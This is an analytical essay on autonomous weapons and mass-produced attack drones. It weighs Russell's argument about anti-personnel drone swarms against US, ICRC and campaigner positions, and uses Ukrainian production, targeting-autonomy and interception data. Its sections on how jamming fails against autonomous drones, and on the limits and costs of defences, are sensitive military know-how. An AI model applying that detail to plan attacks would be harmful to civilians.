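The United States expects AI to identify targets more accurately by combining data from several sensors, and to let weapons strike a particular part of a target instead of destroying all of it. Commanders who can respond faster can also wait longer and learn more before they order a strike. In the American view, a ban could therefore do harm by leaving armies with older "dumb" weapons that are more dangerous to civilians.

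Russia similarly says autonomous weapons can reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state or "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Human Rights Watch regards some of those attitudes as a protection, because compassion can stop a soldier from killing someone.

The United States said in its November 2026 paper that state practice already demonstrates lower risks to civilians. But the paper's best-known examples are missile defences. Recognising an incoming missile over the sea is much easier than recognising a civilian in a street, so the record of these systems is weak evidence about small anti-personnel drones.

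Russell replies in Issues in Science and Technology that the precision argument holds only if autonomous weapons replace today's piloted drones, with the same users, targets and frequency of attack. If an army halves the number of civilians killed in each attack but carries out three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by 50%. Such an increase is plausible because attacks would no longer need pilots, and other buyers may choose their targets less carefully than the United States does.

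The two claims are compatible because American officials compare two weapons in the same attack, while Russell compares a world that has these weapons with one that does not. Drones could make each attack safer for civilians and still lead to more civilian deaths if they made attacks much more frequent. But Russell has not shown that the number of attacks would grow faster than accuracy improved, and the American argument still holds for an army that obeys the law and fights no more often than before.

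Evidence from Ukraine supports Russell's view that the user matters more than the precision of the weapon, since precision does not protect civilians whom the attacker wants to kill. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than in 2024. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that gives the pilot a clear picture and full control until impact, and Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians.

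However, these figures are also a problem for campaigners, because people were flying the drones and human control did not protect the victims either. The figures show what precise weapons can do when people misuse them, but they don't indicate whether software would make more or fewer mistakes than a pilot.

Russell also gives little weight to the hope that robots will spare soldiers. He says that if wars between robot armies worked, countries could settle their disputes by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. That is a good reply to the idea of bloodless war, but it doesn't address a narrower point made by the United States, which suggests that in a single incident, losing an unmanned craft puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing a crew. This may well be true.

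### The humanitarian case

The International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons* summarises four legal objections from Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who speaks for Human Rights Watch in Geneva. They concern distinction, proportionality, accountability and the Martens clause. Distinction is difficult because fighters often hide among civilians, and only subtle differences in behaviour may distinguish them. In her view, proportionality takes more than arithmetic, because commanders draw on experience and moral norms when they weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage.

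The ICRC is as worried about soldiers as about civilians. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a soldier can go from fighting to surrendering within seconds. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that current technology cannot understand signs of injury or surrender from context as a person does. Better face recognition would do less to answer this objection than the example of children with toy guns, because a drone may correctly identify a soldier whom it would be illegal to kill.

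Predictability is a separate problem. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that whoever launches an autonomous weapon probably does not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area it covers, the less the commander's judgement at launch applies to the situation the weapon encounters. A drone that spends an hour looking for armed men in a town therefore raises far more difficulty than a guided missile that flies for only a minute towards a known warship.

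Campaigners want the law to require human control. The American delegation refused that phrase in March 2026 and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States argues that someone can control every function of a weapon and still approve each strike by reflex rather than judgement. Events in Gaza support this argument. Israeli operators often spent only about 20 seconds on each person whom Lavender, an AI targeting system, had marked as a target, according to the Lieber Institute's article on the United States. But careful judgement at launch is not enough if nobody can stop the weapon when the situation changes. Docherty therefore had good reason to ask, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), for the word "human" to apply to both judgement and control.

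The accountability objection is that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, there may be nobody who can fairly be punished. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, imagines a robot that is sent to clear a building of insurgents and kills the civilians inside. The programmer may never have imagined such a situation, and the commander may have had no reason to expect what the robot did. Punishing either might be unfair, but punishing nobody would weaken the law's power to deter. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) concludes that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

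The United States replies that states and commanders remain responsible whatever weapon they use, and that automatic logs could make investigations easier. Horowitz adds that holding commanders liable would encourage them to use only weapons they understood. He also points out that conventional weapons raise the same problem. When an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction. Campaigners could reply that the Patriot is itself highly automated, and that the existing gap in accountability will widen as machines make more of the decisions.

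The objection from human dignity is that it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, even if it makes no mistake and a human would have made the same decision, because nobody has recognised the victim as a human being. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls such killing "morally repugnant", and some people in the arms business and the armed forces agree. Russell quotes Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms company BAE Systems, who said in 2016 that delegating the decision to kill was "fundamentally wrong".

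Russia answers that humanity and public conscience cannot by themselves justify banning a weapon. The United States argues that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is probably more ethical than refusing to. An artillery crew firing at a distant position doesn't consider its victims as individuals either, which is a further difficulty for the dignity argument. But the crew has chosen the place and the moment, while a drone that searches for anyone matching a description may kill a person nobody chose. The dignity argument is therefore more convincing against the drones Russell describes than against a missile fired at a particular tank.

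### Two tiers, and a ban on targeting people

The ICRC proposes that states ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover those that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, namely unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. The restrictions would limit the other weapons' types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. An automatic defence against missiles would remain legal under such limits.

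The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would also apply whenever a weapon's target profile, the stored description the weapon searches for, represents a person.

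This wording would cover the drones in *Slaughterbots*, however accurate they were and even if their victims were soldiers. States would not have to decide whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction, or how many drones it would need to count as one.

The ICRC supports the ban partly because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who can no longer fight. It also expects police forces to adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and it warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire them. This last concern is close to Russell's, but it does not include his claim about numbers.

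A drone programmed to attack cars might escape a ban that mentions only people, even though it would kill the passengers. The ICRC's other main addition would help prevent this by restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These objects do not become civilian between launch and impact, whereas a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon.

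The United States says it also supports a two-tier approach, but its first tier is much narrower. The draft articles it submitted with six allies prohibit weapons designed to target civilians, weapons whose attacks would invariably do excessive harm to civilians, and weapons whose attacks would fall outside the responsibility of commanders. A small drone designed to hunt enemy soldiers could comply with all three prohibitions, and a government could then buy any number of them.

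The expert group's draft report of July 2026 contained neither of the ICRC's proposed additions. The ICRC urged states to insert both and adopt the strengthened text, though it considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations without them. Human Rights Watch was willing to leave the ban on targeting people until the negotiations. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots also wanted negotiators to take up that ban, and complained that talks focused on compliance with the law risked understating the wider importance of human control.

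One provision in the draft comes close to Russell's concern. According to Human Rights Watch, the measures for keeping human control included limits on scale and on the number of engagements. These limits could stop a commander from lawfully launching thousands of drones with one order, but they would not stop a government from stockpiling them or a less scrupulous owner from launching them.

### Where Russell and the campaigners disagree

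Russell would welcome a ban on weapons that target people, but he thinks campaigners made a strategic error by emphasising accidental killings. In his view, they overlooked deliberate killings, such as those of fighters in full retreat in the autonomous attack reported in Libya in 2020. He considers those killings a violation of military necessity. That legal judgement is debatable, because soldiers who retreat without surrendering are generally lawful targets. His broader point still holds, because a drone that does exactly what its owner wants may be more dangerous than one that makes mistakes.

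He also disagreed with them about timing. When he prepared his 2015 testimony, Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said it would take 18 months at most.

In his essay, Russell mentions the accountability gap as a campaigners' argument, but he does not rely on it either. He then gives the reply of the weapons' supporters, that there is no new gap between criminal intent and criminal negligence. Someone who launches a drone to murder civilians is guilty of a crime of intent, and someone who launches it recklessly may be guilty of negligence. If neither applies, the death is an accident, as with any other weapon. Russell neither endorses this reply nor answers it. The reply is less reassuring if the weapons are unpredictable, because more deaths would then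 count as accidents.

Russell disagrees with the moral argument mainly over tactics, and he attributes part of the success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons to their moral simplicity. He also makes an argument that is as much humanitarian as strategic, writing that autonomous weapons threaten the right to "security of person" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Campaigners have good reasons to keep making humanitarian arguments. The ICRC points to treaties that have taken this approach, especially the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons became widespread. Humanitarian objections also apply to a single drone, so they do not depend on a forecast that someone will build a million of them. Stop Killer Robots can point to autonomous weapons already in use in Ukraine.

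Russell's appeal to self-interest has not worked any better with the United States government. In its 2024 submission, the United States considered the risks of proliferation, instability and escalation, and said it was not persuaded that they called for new arms control. Its main reason was that responsible states had used autonomous weapons for years without such consequences. It was referring mostly to ship and air defences, which could not be launched at a city in their millions, so this experience does not refute Russell's argument.

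## Can such drones be mass-produced and work without operators?

The war in Ukraine is a better test of Russell's argument than decades of ship defences, because both armies use small, cheap attack drones by the million. By late 2026, factories were making drones in the numbers he predicted, and software could steer some of them into a target without a pilot. However, people still chose the targets for most drones, and no army appears to have fielded a weapon as small as the one in *Slaughterbots*.

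### Production and price

The most common attack drone in the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot watches the camera feed through goggles and flies the drone into the target. According to Statement's *Russia's drone industry surges as wider war machine slows*, Ukraine's forces expected to receive three million FPV drones in 2025. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* that Ukraine would make eight or nine million in 2026. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the country's drone output at ten million a year and set a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

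Both men have reasons to make Ukraine's industry look strong, but the defence ministry's purchases suggest a similar rise. By October 2026, its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026).

Russia keeps its output secret. Ukrainian military intelligence believes Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, or about 20,000 a day, according to ThePrint's *Russia's aircraft production booms as Putin bets on drone war* (2026). RBC-Ukraine adds that the Ukrainian general staff expects Russia to make about three million more than in 2025. Denis Manturov, a Russian deputy prime minister, put output at just over 15,000 a day, according to vg-news.ru's *Запад напуган объемом выпуска российских FPV-дронов по 15 000 аппаратов в день*, and said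 that in 2023 it took a month to make that many. At Manturov's rate, Russia would make a million drones in about 67 days.

Larger aircraft are far scarcer. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) cites a Ukrainian estimate that Russia raised its production of long-range drones from 15,000 in 2024 to more than 30,000. Russia's air force has received only 76 new Sukhoi fighters and strike aircraft since the invasion began, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Aircraft Output More Than Doubles as Drone Production Surges* (2026). This supports Russell's view that weapons can be produced in greater numbers when they are small and carry no crew. These figures are not evidence of autonomy, since nearly all FPV drones have remote pilots.

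Comparable figures for China's own military production are hard to find, but Chinese companies supply many of the parts in other countries' drones. A spokesman for Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said that Russia depends critically on Chinese parts, including engines, processors and navigation equipment. The United States is well behind. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027, roughly what Ukraine makes in nine days at Firsov's rate. It ordered about 30,000 after a first round of trials and plans to buy about 60,000 after a second, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*.

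These purchases let us check the price estimates in the debate. In *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017), Weaver estimated that he could make the film's weapon for about $200 each, given a $10 million budget and a large enough production run. The Ukrainian FPV drone that destroyed a Russian helicopter in July 2026 cost $400, according to Chiu (2026) in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*. American drones cost more. When the Pentagon announced its programme in December 2025, it planned to pay $5,000 per drone at first and $2,300 by the final phase.

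| Estimate or purchase | Price of one drone | Cost of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's comparison with landmines | about $6 | $6 million |
| Aguirre's assumption | $100 | $100 million |
| Weaver's estimate | about $200 | $200 million |
| Ukrainian FPV drone, 2026 | about $400 | $400 million |
| Pentagon's target for its final phase | $2,300 | $2.3 billion |

Weaver's estimate came closest, although it was for a smaller, smarter drone than the one Ukraine buys. Russell's figure is more than 60 times too low. Even so, a government could afford a million drones at any of these prices. Ukraine set aside around €30 billion in 2026 to buy nine million, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in the newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*. That averages about €3,300 per drone, presumably because the total includes long-range drones as well as cheap FPVs.

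Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, has attributed as much as half of Ukraine's current losses to FPV drones, and Choussat puts their share of all casualties in the war at 80%. But Ukraine and Russia together now make about a million FPV drones every three to four weeks. A million nearly perfect weapons would kill hundreds of thousands of people a month, far more than the war does. Choussat estimates that three quarters of drones never reach a target. Many of the others hit vehicles, or soldiers whom another drone has already wounded.

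Soldiers have also adapted. Firsov said that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 men early in the war but now have two to four, because larger groups attract drones. This is good evidence that each drone kills fewer people once its targets know what to expect. But armies took years to learn this, and people in a city under surprise attack would have minutes.

### Libya and the Kargu-2

The best-known claim that an autonomous drone has attacked people comes from a UN panel of experts on Libya, which reported in March 2021 on fighting in 2020. Forces loyal to the government in Tripoli were pursuing the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that either piloted drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's convoys and soldiers. It described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity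 between the operator and the munition".

The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or explain how it knew that the drones were working without an operator. Its wording would still be accurate if the piloted drones had done all the killing. Two months later, newspapers turned this into a story about a drone that had hunted down a human being without orders, perhaps for the first time. Russell also goes further than the panel by treating the episode as an autonomous attack that killed fighters in full retreat.

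The chief executive of STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his company had earlier advertised the drone's autonomous abilities. The panel's report does not establish that anyone used the Kargu-2 autonomously in Libya, though someone may well have. The attack near Bakhmut that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes is a better-documented case of software choosing and killing people.

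### What software does in Ukraine

Much of the autonomy in drones used in Ukraine operates only in the last stretch of flight. A pilot flies the drone towards the front, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it, usually for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the pilot's radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

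This is a large gain, but it does not make the drone an autonomous weapon by Russell's definition, because a person has picked the target. It also does little to reduce the number of pilots needed, since each drone still needs one for most of its flight. It affects Russell's argument mainly by making each drone more likely to hit its target.

Armies have a strong reason to give drones more autonomy because they cannot rely on their communications. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, an American satellite service, reportedly caused every Ukrainian mission that used it to fail within three days, according to Kryzhanivska. A drone that makes all its own decisions would not have this problem. Ukraine's battlefield video is also valuable for training software to recognise targets, and Britain has signed an agreement giving its companies access to such data to develop AI drone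 swarms.

Russia seems to have gone further with its long-range drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that week that Russia had struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Analysts told the newsletter's readers to expect more, since they suspect Russia has been flying jet-powered drones in daylight, when the drones are easier to shoot down, to train such systems.

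Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Zelensky on technology, said after the attack that Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be. A drone that does this needs no pilot, but it is much less selective than the weapon Russell describes. These drones are also far larger than a small anti-personnel drone, so they can carry a bigger computer and battery.

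### How many drones can one person direct?

Scharre talked about one person launching a hundred drones, but the examples from combat and live-fire tests involve far fewer. On 13 January 2026, at a military range in Florida, one operator used three drones to destroy three targets at the same time. Prus reports in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that Auterion, which supplied the software, called this the first strike of its kind with small, cheap drones and live warheads. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and guidance.

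Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion and sells the alternative, said afterwards that the model of one pilot for each drone was obsolete, though three drones is a modest start. The Wall Street Journal described a similar ratio on the battlefield in September 2025, when a Ukrainian unit was using groups of drones that coordinated the timing of their strikes. The unit typically used three drones and had tried eight. A mission took three people instead of the previous nine, and a human still decided whether to attack.

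Computers can fly many more drones at once than these small numbers suggest. Intel's light shows had already put more than 2,000 in the air together by 2018. Judging targets, however, takes up people's time. The Israeli operators who spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by the Lavender system could each have approved 180 targets an hour. At that rate, one person would need more than seven months without a break to approve a million. Even careless human approval would therefore prevent the attack Russell fears, unless the attacker had thousands of people to do it.

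Russell is therefore right that the decisive step is to stop requiring a person to approve each target. This requires no further advance in drone flight. A government could do it by changing its orders once it trusted the software or no longer cared about mistakes. The attack near Bakhmut suggests that some units have already taken this step on a small scale.

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced Autonomous Warfare Command. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes its task as building autonomous and robotic equipment and providing it to all the armed forces. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon needs legislation from Congress and hopes to establish the command by 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers and engineers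 together to adapt equipment quickly.

Hegseth's announcement shows that the Pentagon takes these weapons seriously, but it does not establish whether people or the drones themselves will choose targets. The department uses "autonomous" broadly, including for drones that only navigate by themselves. Hegseth also announced new military specialisms and career paths for "autonomous warfighters", so he evidently expects autonomous systems to require many people.

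### Why nobody has fielded the film's weapon

FPV drones are much bigger than the weapon in the film. Most would leave little room in a rucksack, and they commonly carry a kilogram or more of explosive. Armies use palm-sized aircraft for reconnaissance. British soldiers in Afghanistan flew the Black Hornet, a Norwegian helicopter that weighed less than 20 grams and could look over a wall or round a corner. It had a human pilot and carried no explosive. Britain's 2013 contract for 160 of them cost £20 million, or £125,000 each including support. Mass production would make them much cheaper, as Russell's toy quadcopters suggest, but the toys cannot do what the Black Hornet does.

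Power is the main difficulty. A hovering drone must constantly push air downwards to stay up, which drains its battery in minutes. Very small propellers and motors waste more energy, although in theory a smaller copy of the same drone should do no worse because it has less weight to lift. The camera and processor that recognise people also need about as much power in a small drone as in a large one, so they use a larger share of a small battery's energy. A popular research quadcopter weighs 27 grams, the most that Russell's container would allow for each weapon, and flies for about seven minutes.

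Russell expected special-purpose chips to solve the computing problem, and some evidence supports this. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna got a quadcopter of that weight to follow a lane and stop for obstacles, using a processor that drew less than a tenth of a watt. However, following a lane is much easier than searching a city for a person, and the quadcopter carried nothing else. Choussat points out that fist-sized reconnaissance drones and software that can track people are both already at the front. But the software is not in the fist-sized drones. His example of a weapon that has it is the Russian V2U, a winged aircraft far larger than a fist.

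Armies also have little reason to want a weapon this small, because they want drones that can fly a long way and destroy a vehicle. In the Pentagon's first trials, only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, according to Harper, all 11 models that entered the long-distance test flew 15 kilometres. Such competition rewards bigger batteries. But the trials also included a separate contest for fighting at close quarters, which might eventually encourage smaller designs.

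A drone's size matters less to a government than to a small group, since Russia and Ukraine already supply their fronts with millions of larger drones.

### The drones in the lorries

Ukraine has shown that lorries can carry hidden drones close to their targets. On 1 June 2025 its security service, the SBU, launched 117 FPV drones from lorries parked near several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU had concealed the drones in wooden cabins whose roofs opened by remote control. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten.

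This is strong evidence for one part of Russell's case. Russia did not find the lorries in time, even though it was at war, had a powerful internal security service and was guarding some of its most valuable aircraft. The drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying, so people can help to deliver such weapons without knowing it.

The operation also took a lot of work. Zelensky said that it took more than 18 months to prepare and that each of the 117 drones had its own pilot, with software ready to take over if the pilot lost the signal. Full autonomy would have removed the need for those pilots, as Russell argues, but the SBU would still have needed agents to get the drones into Russia, assemble them and arrange the transport. Russell's container holds about 8,500 times as many drones, and nobody knows whether a secret operation could grow that much without being discovered. Parked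 bombers are also easier targets than people, because they are large and stand in known places, whereas people move and take shelter.

### Is any new technology needed?

Choussat argued in 2026 that drones could become weapons of mass destruction using technology that mostly exists. Drones can already find their way through buildings and follow people. According to Choussat, jamming drones leads to more autonomous ones, much as overuse of antibiotics leads to resistant bacteria. Choussat also argues that a drone meant to kill civilians at random only has to recognise a human being, which is much easier than telling an enemy soldier from a civilian or a tank from a tractor, as an army's drone must. Choussat fears that some states will leave out the better sensors and software needed to make these distinctions, because the weapon is cheaper without them.

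If that is right, the weapon is closer than most people in the debate assume, but it would not be the selective weapon Russell describes. Choussat also warns of drones that pick out political targets, which would need the accuracy that the cheap version lacks.

One reader objected that the drones would add little, because anyone who wants to kill at random already has cheaper and simpler ways to do it. Choussat answered that a small load of drones could threaten far more people than the same load of ordinary munitions, which might make them attractive as a deterrent. Another reader suggested that weak states would want the drones for this purpose, to threaten unacceptable retaliation without a nuclear weapon. On this view, the most likely owner is a government that hopes never to use them, though deterrence can still fail.

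Other readers accepted that the parts exist but doubted that they would be easy to put together. One called this a very hard engineering problem that would take repeated testing, which is difficult to do in secret. The Pentagon's trials support this view: most drones from experienced companies with official support fell short of 10 kilometres at the first attempt. Choussat conceded that countries able to mass-produce such drones had not done so, and explained that armies in ordinary wars need weapons that can discriminate.

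Russell was right that small attack drones would be cheap enough to make by the million, and that the need for human attention limits how many can attack at once. Software has begun to remove that limit, but mostly for only a few drones at a time. His predictions that the weapons would cost about as much as a landmine and measure a few centimetres across have not come true. Nor has anyone shown that a single drone can be cheap, tiny and able to hunt people in a city by itself. A government could use larger drones instead, however, and would need little accuracy if it did not mind whom it killed.

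## Could defences cope, and could armed groups obtain large numbers?

Scharre expected defences to blunt an attack by small drones and governments to keep such weapons from terrorists. Russell knew of no effective defence in 2017, and he thinks terrorists will buy the drones once major powers mass-produce them. Ukraine now stops most of the drones Russia launches, but it has had years to prepare, which a city under surprise attack would not have. Armed groups use drones far more than they did in 2018, but tens at a time rather than thousands.

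### How the defences work

*Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a CNAS study of American drone defences, concludes that no single system can defeat every kind of drone. Detecting a small drone is often the hardest part of stopping it. Radars built to spot fast, high-flying jets can easily miss small, slow drones near the ground. Cameras and microphones work only at short range, and bad weather or noise interferes with them. Many Russian and Ukrainian soldiers therefore carry cheap receivers that pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. More advanced receivers can also locate the pilot.

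Jammers attack the same radio link by drowning out the pilot's signals, which makes the drone fly home or fall to the ground. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider this one of the most effective ways to stop commercial drones. But as Weaver pointed out in 2017, an autonomous drone has no link to its operator to jam. Receivers that detect drones by their radio link would also miss it, and investigators would lose one way of finding whoever launched it. Blocking or falsifying satellite navigation signals would still work against autonomous drones that depend on them.

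The other defences act on the drone itself, so they work whether or not it has a pilot. Guns fire quickly and use cheap ammunition, but they have a short range. Rockets and missiles reach further but cost more. Interceptor drones fly into the attacking drone. Lasers burn or blind one drone at a time and have to stay pointed at it, which is harder in dust or humidity. High-power microwaves damage the electronics of many drones at once, and Pettyjohn and Campbell think they may be the only technology that can stop a large swarm of small drones. But their range is only a few kilometres, and they can also damage the defender's electronics. Nets, cages and walls can keep the explosion away from people, but they do not stop the attack.

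Autonomy makes most of these defences less effective by increasing the number of drones that can arrive together. A gun or laser that can handle ten drones a minute is a good defence against a group with five pilots, but a poor one once the group no longer needs pilots. *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (Ware 2019) quotes Scharre as calling swarms "devilishly hard to target", a less confident view than his remark about chicken wire.

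### Interception over Ukraine

The most detailed figures are for the Shahed, an Iranian-designed winged drone with a large warhead. Russia launches Shaheds at Ukrainian cities from hundreds of kilometres away. The original model has a propeller, and in 2026 Russia began using large numbers of faster, jet-powered versions. In October 2026 Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75%, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026).

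Ukraine has become better at stopping Russia's jet-powered drones since they appeared in large numbers. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives the rates for September and early December, and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the rate for a week in late November.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped | Source |
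|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | not given | Fenbert |
| October | 66% | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% | Vivdych |
| Early December | 80% | 95–100% | Fenbert |

These are official Ukrainian figures, and the government has an interest in showing progress. They also make the remaining danger look smaller than it is. The October rates differ by 23 percentage points, but jet-powered drones got through about three times as often as ordinary ones (34% compared with 11%). Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called even the remaining 20% in December "a bloody awful situation".

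Some researchers doubt that drones have given attackers a lasting advantage. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (*International Security*, 2022), Antonio Calcara and four colleagues examined the conflicts in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that drones were vulnerable to competent air defences and electronic warfare, and that attackers and defenders kept adapting to each other. Their evidence came mostly from aircraft much larger and more expensive than today's small attack drones.

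The air war over Ukraine in 2026 mostly fits their account. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine used more interceptor drones in the spring, with almost 55% more flights in March than in February. By May, the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, and then its attacks declined. But it launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped fell. By December, Ukraine had reversed much of that fall.

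Neither side kept its advantage for more than a few months. That is less reassuring for a city than for an army that has to hold out for years, because an attacker intent on mass killing could strike when defences were behind. Thomas Rothacher, deputy head of the Swiss arms procurement agency, said that no defence yet worked against all drones and that defending was harder than attacking, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss should develop own drones system, says arms official*. He was also arguing that Switzerland should build up its own drone industry.

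The Shahed figures do not carry over directly to Russell's scenario. A Shahed is more than three metres long and often spends hours over Ukrainian territory, which gives defenders time to track it. People in a city might have only minutes to react to small drones released nearby. Russell's scenario also involves far more drones. To stop 95% of a million drones, defenders would have to stop 950,000 in a single attack, almost 200 times as many as Ukraine destroyed in all of October, and 50,000 would still get through.

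### The cost of defence

An American anti-drone rocket costs less than $20,000 and a short-range missile costs between $450,000 and $1 million, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. Kozlowskyj's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* (2025) puts the price of the small commercial drones that armed groups use at less than $1,000. Ukraine's FPV drones cost about $400. A rocket can therefore cost as much as 50 FPV drones, and a missile costs the same as about 1,100 to 2,500 of them. A million FPV drones would cost about $400 million, and stopping them could take up to $20 billion worth of rockets, even if every rocket hit its target.

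Cheaper defences narrow this gap. Gun ammunition is cheap, as is each shot from a laser or microwave weapon after the initial purchase. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that interceptor drones tend to cost more than simple rockets, but Ukrainian companies sell basic models for a few thousand dollars. That price makes sense against a Shahed, which costs tens of thousands, but is too high for stopping an FPV drone.

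Comparing prices can mislead, because spending $20,000 to stop a cheaper drone is worthwhile if it saves a crowded bus. Shortages are often the more immediate problem. F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys, but Drapatyi said that air-to-air missiles were in short supply. In June 2025 the United States diverted anti-drone rockets meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East. If two wars can exhaust the supply of these rockets, a city at peace is unlikely to have enough in stock.

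### Defending a city

A military base is much easier to protect than a city. It covers a few square kilometres, its commander can close the gates and order everyone into shelters, and the noise of defensive guns is acceptable there. Soldiers at the front have dugouts and can accept jamming that also cuts off their own phones. Russell's claim about mass destruction concerns civilians, who have none of these advantages.

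A microwave weapon that reached three kilometres in every direction would cover about 28 square kilometres. Kyiv covers roughly 840, so protecting the city would take at least 30 of them, even if their areas didn't overlap and no buildings stood in the way. Each one might also damage the electronics in nearby hospitals and cars. Weaver argued that governments cannot "just open fire with lasers or bullets" in places full of civilians. He wanted cheap defences that were safe enough that a stray shot would hurt somebody rather than maim or kill. US law also restricts who may attack a drone and how, which is one reason Pettyjohn and Campbell left the American homeland out of their study. Ware cites an estimate that protecting Western cities would cost billions of dollars.

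Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian forces, is the nearest thing to a test. Russian pilots there use small drones to hunt civilians on foot and in cars, buses and ambulances, which residents call the "human safari". A UN commission of inquiry found that these attacks were crimes against humanity, according to ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026). In August 2026 the city faced 200 to 350 drones a day, according to Іванченко (2026) in *Щодня Херсон атакують від 200 до 350 російських дронів*, and attacks on the city and its region had increased by about 60% since the start of the year. In October the regional governor reported up to 6,500 drone strikes a week across the region, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast*.

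Kherson's regional authorities said that Ukrainian forces suppressed 93% of more than 5,600 drones in the first week of June, according to Укрінформ's *Херсонщину за тиждень атакували понад 5,6 тисячі російських дронів*. That left almost 400. Fibre-optic cables guide 10% to 50% of the drones there, depending on the area. Radio jamming does not work against those, so the defenders must also be stopping drones in other ways. But if jamming accounts for much of the 93%, the rate would be a good deal lower against autonomous drones. Kherson has also hung nets over its roads, much as Scharre suggested, but Іванченко reports that they do not always help.

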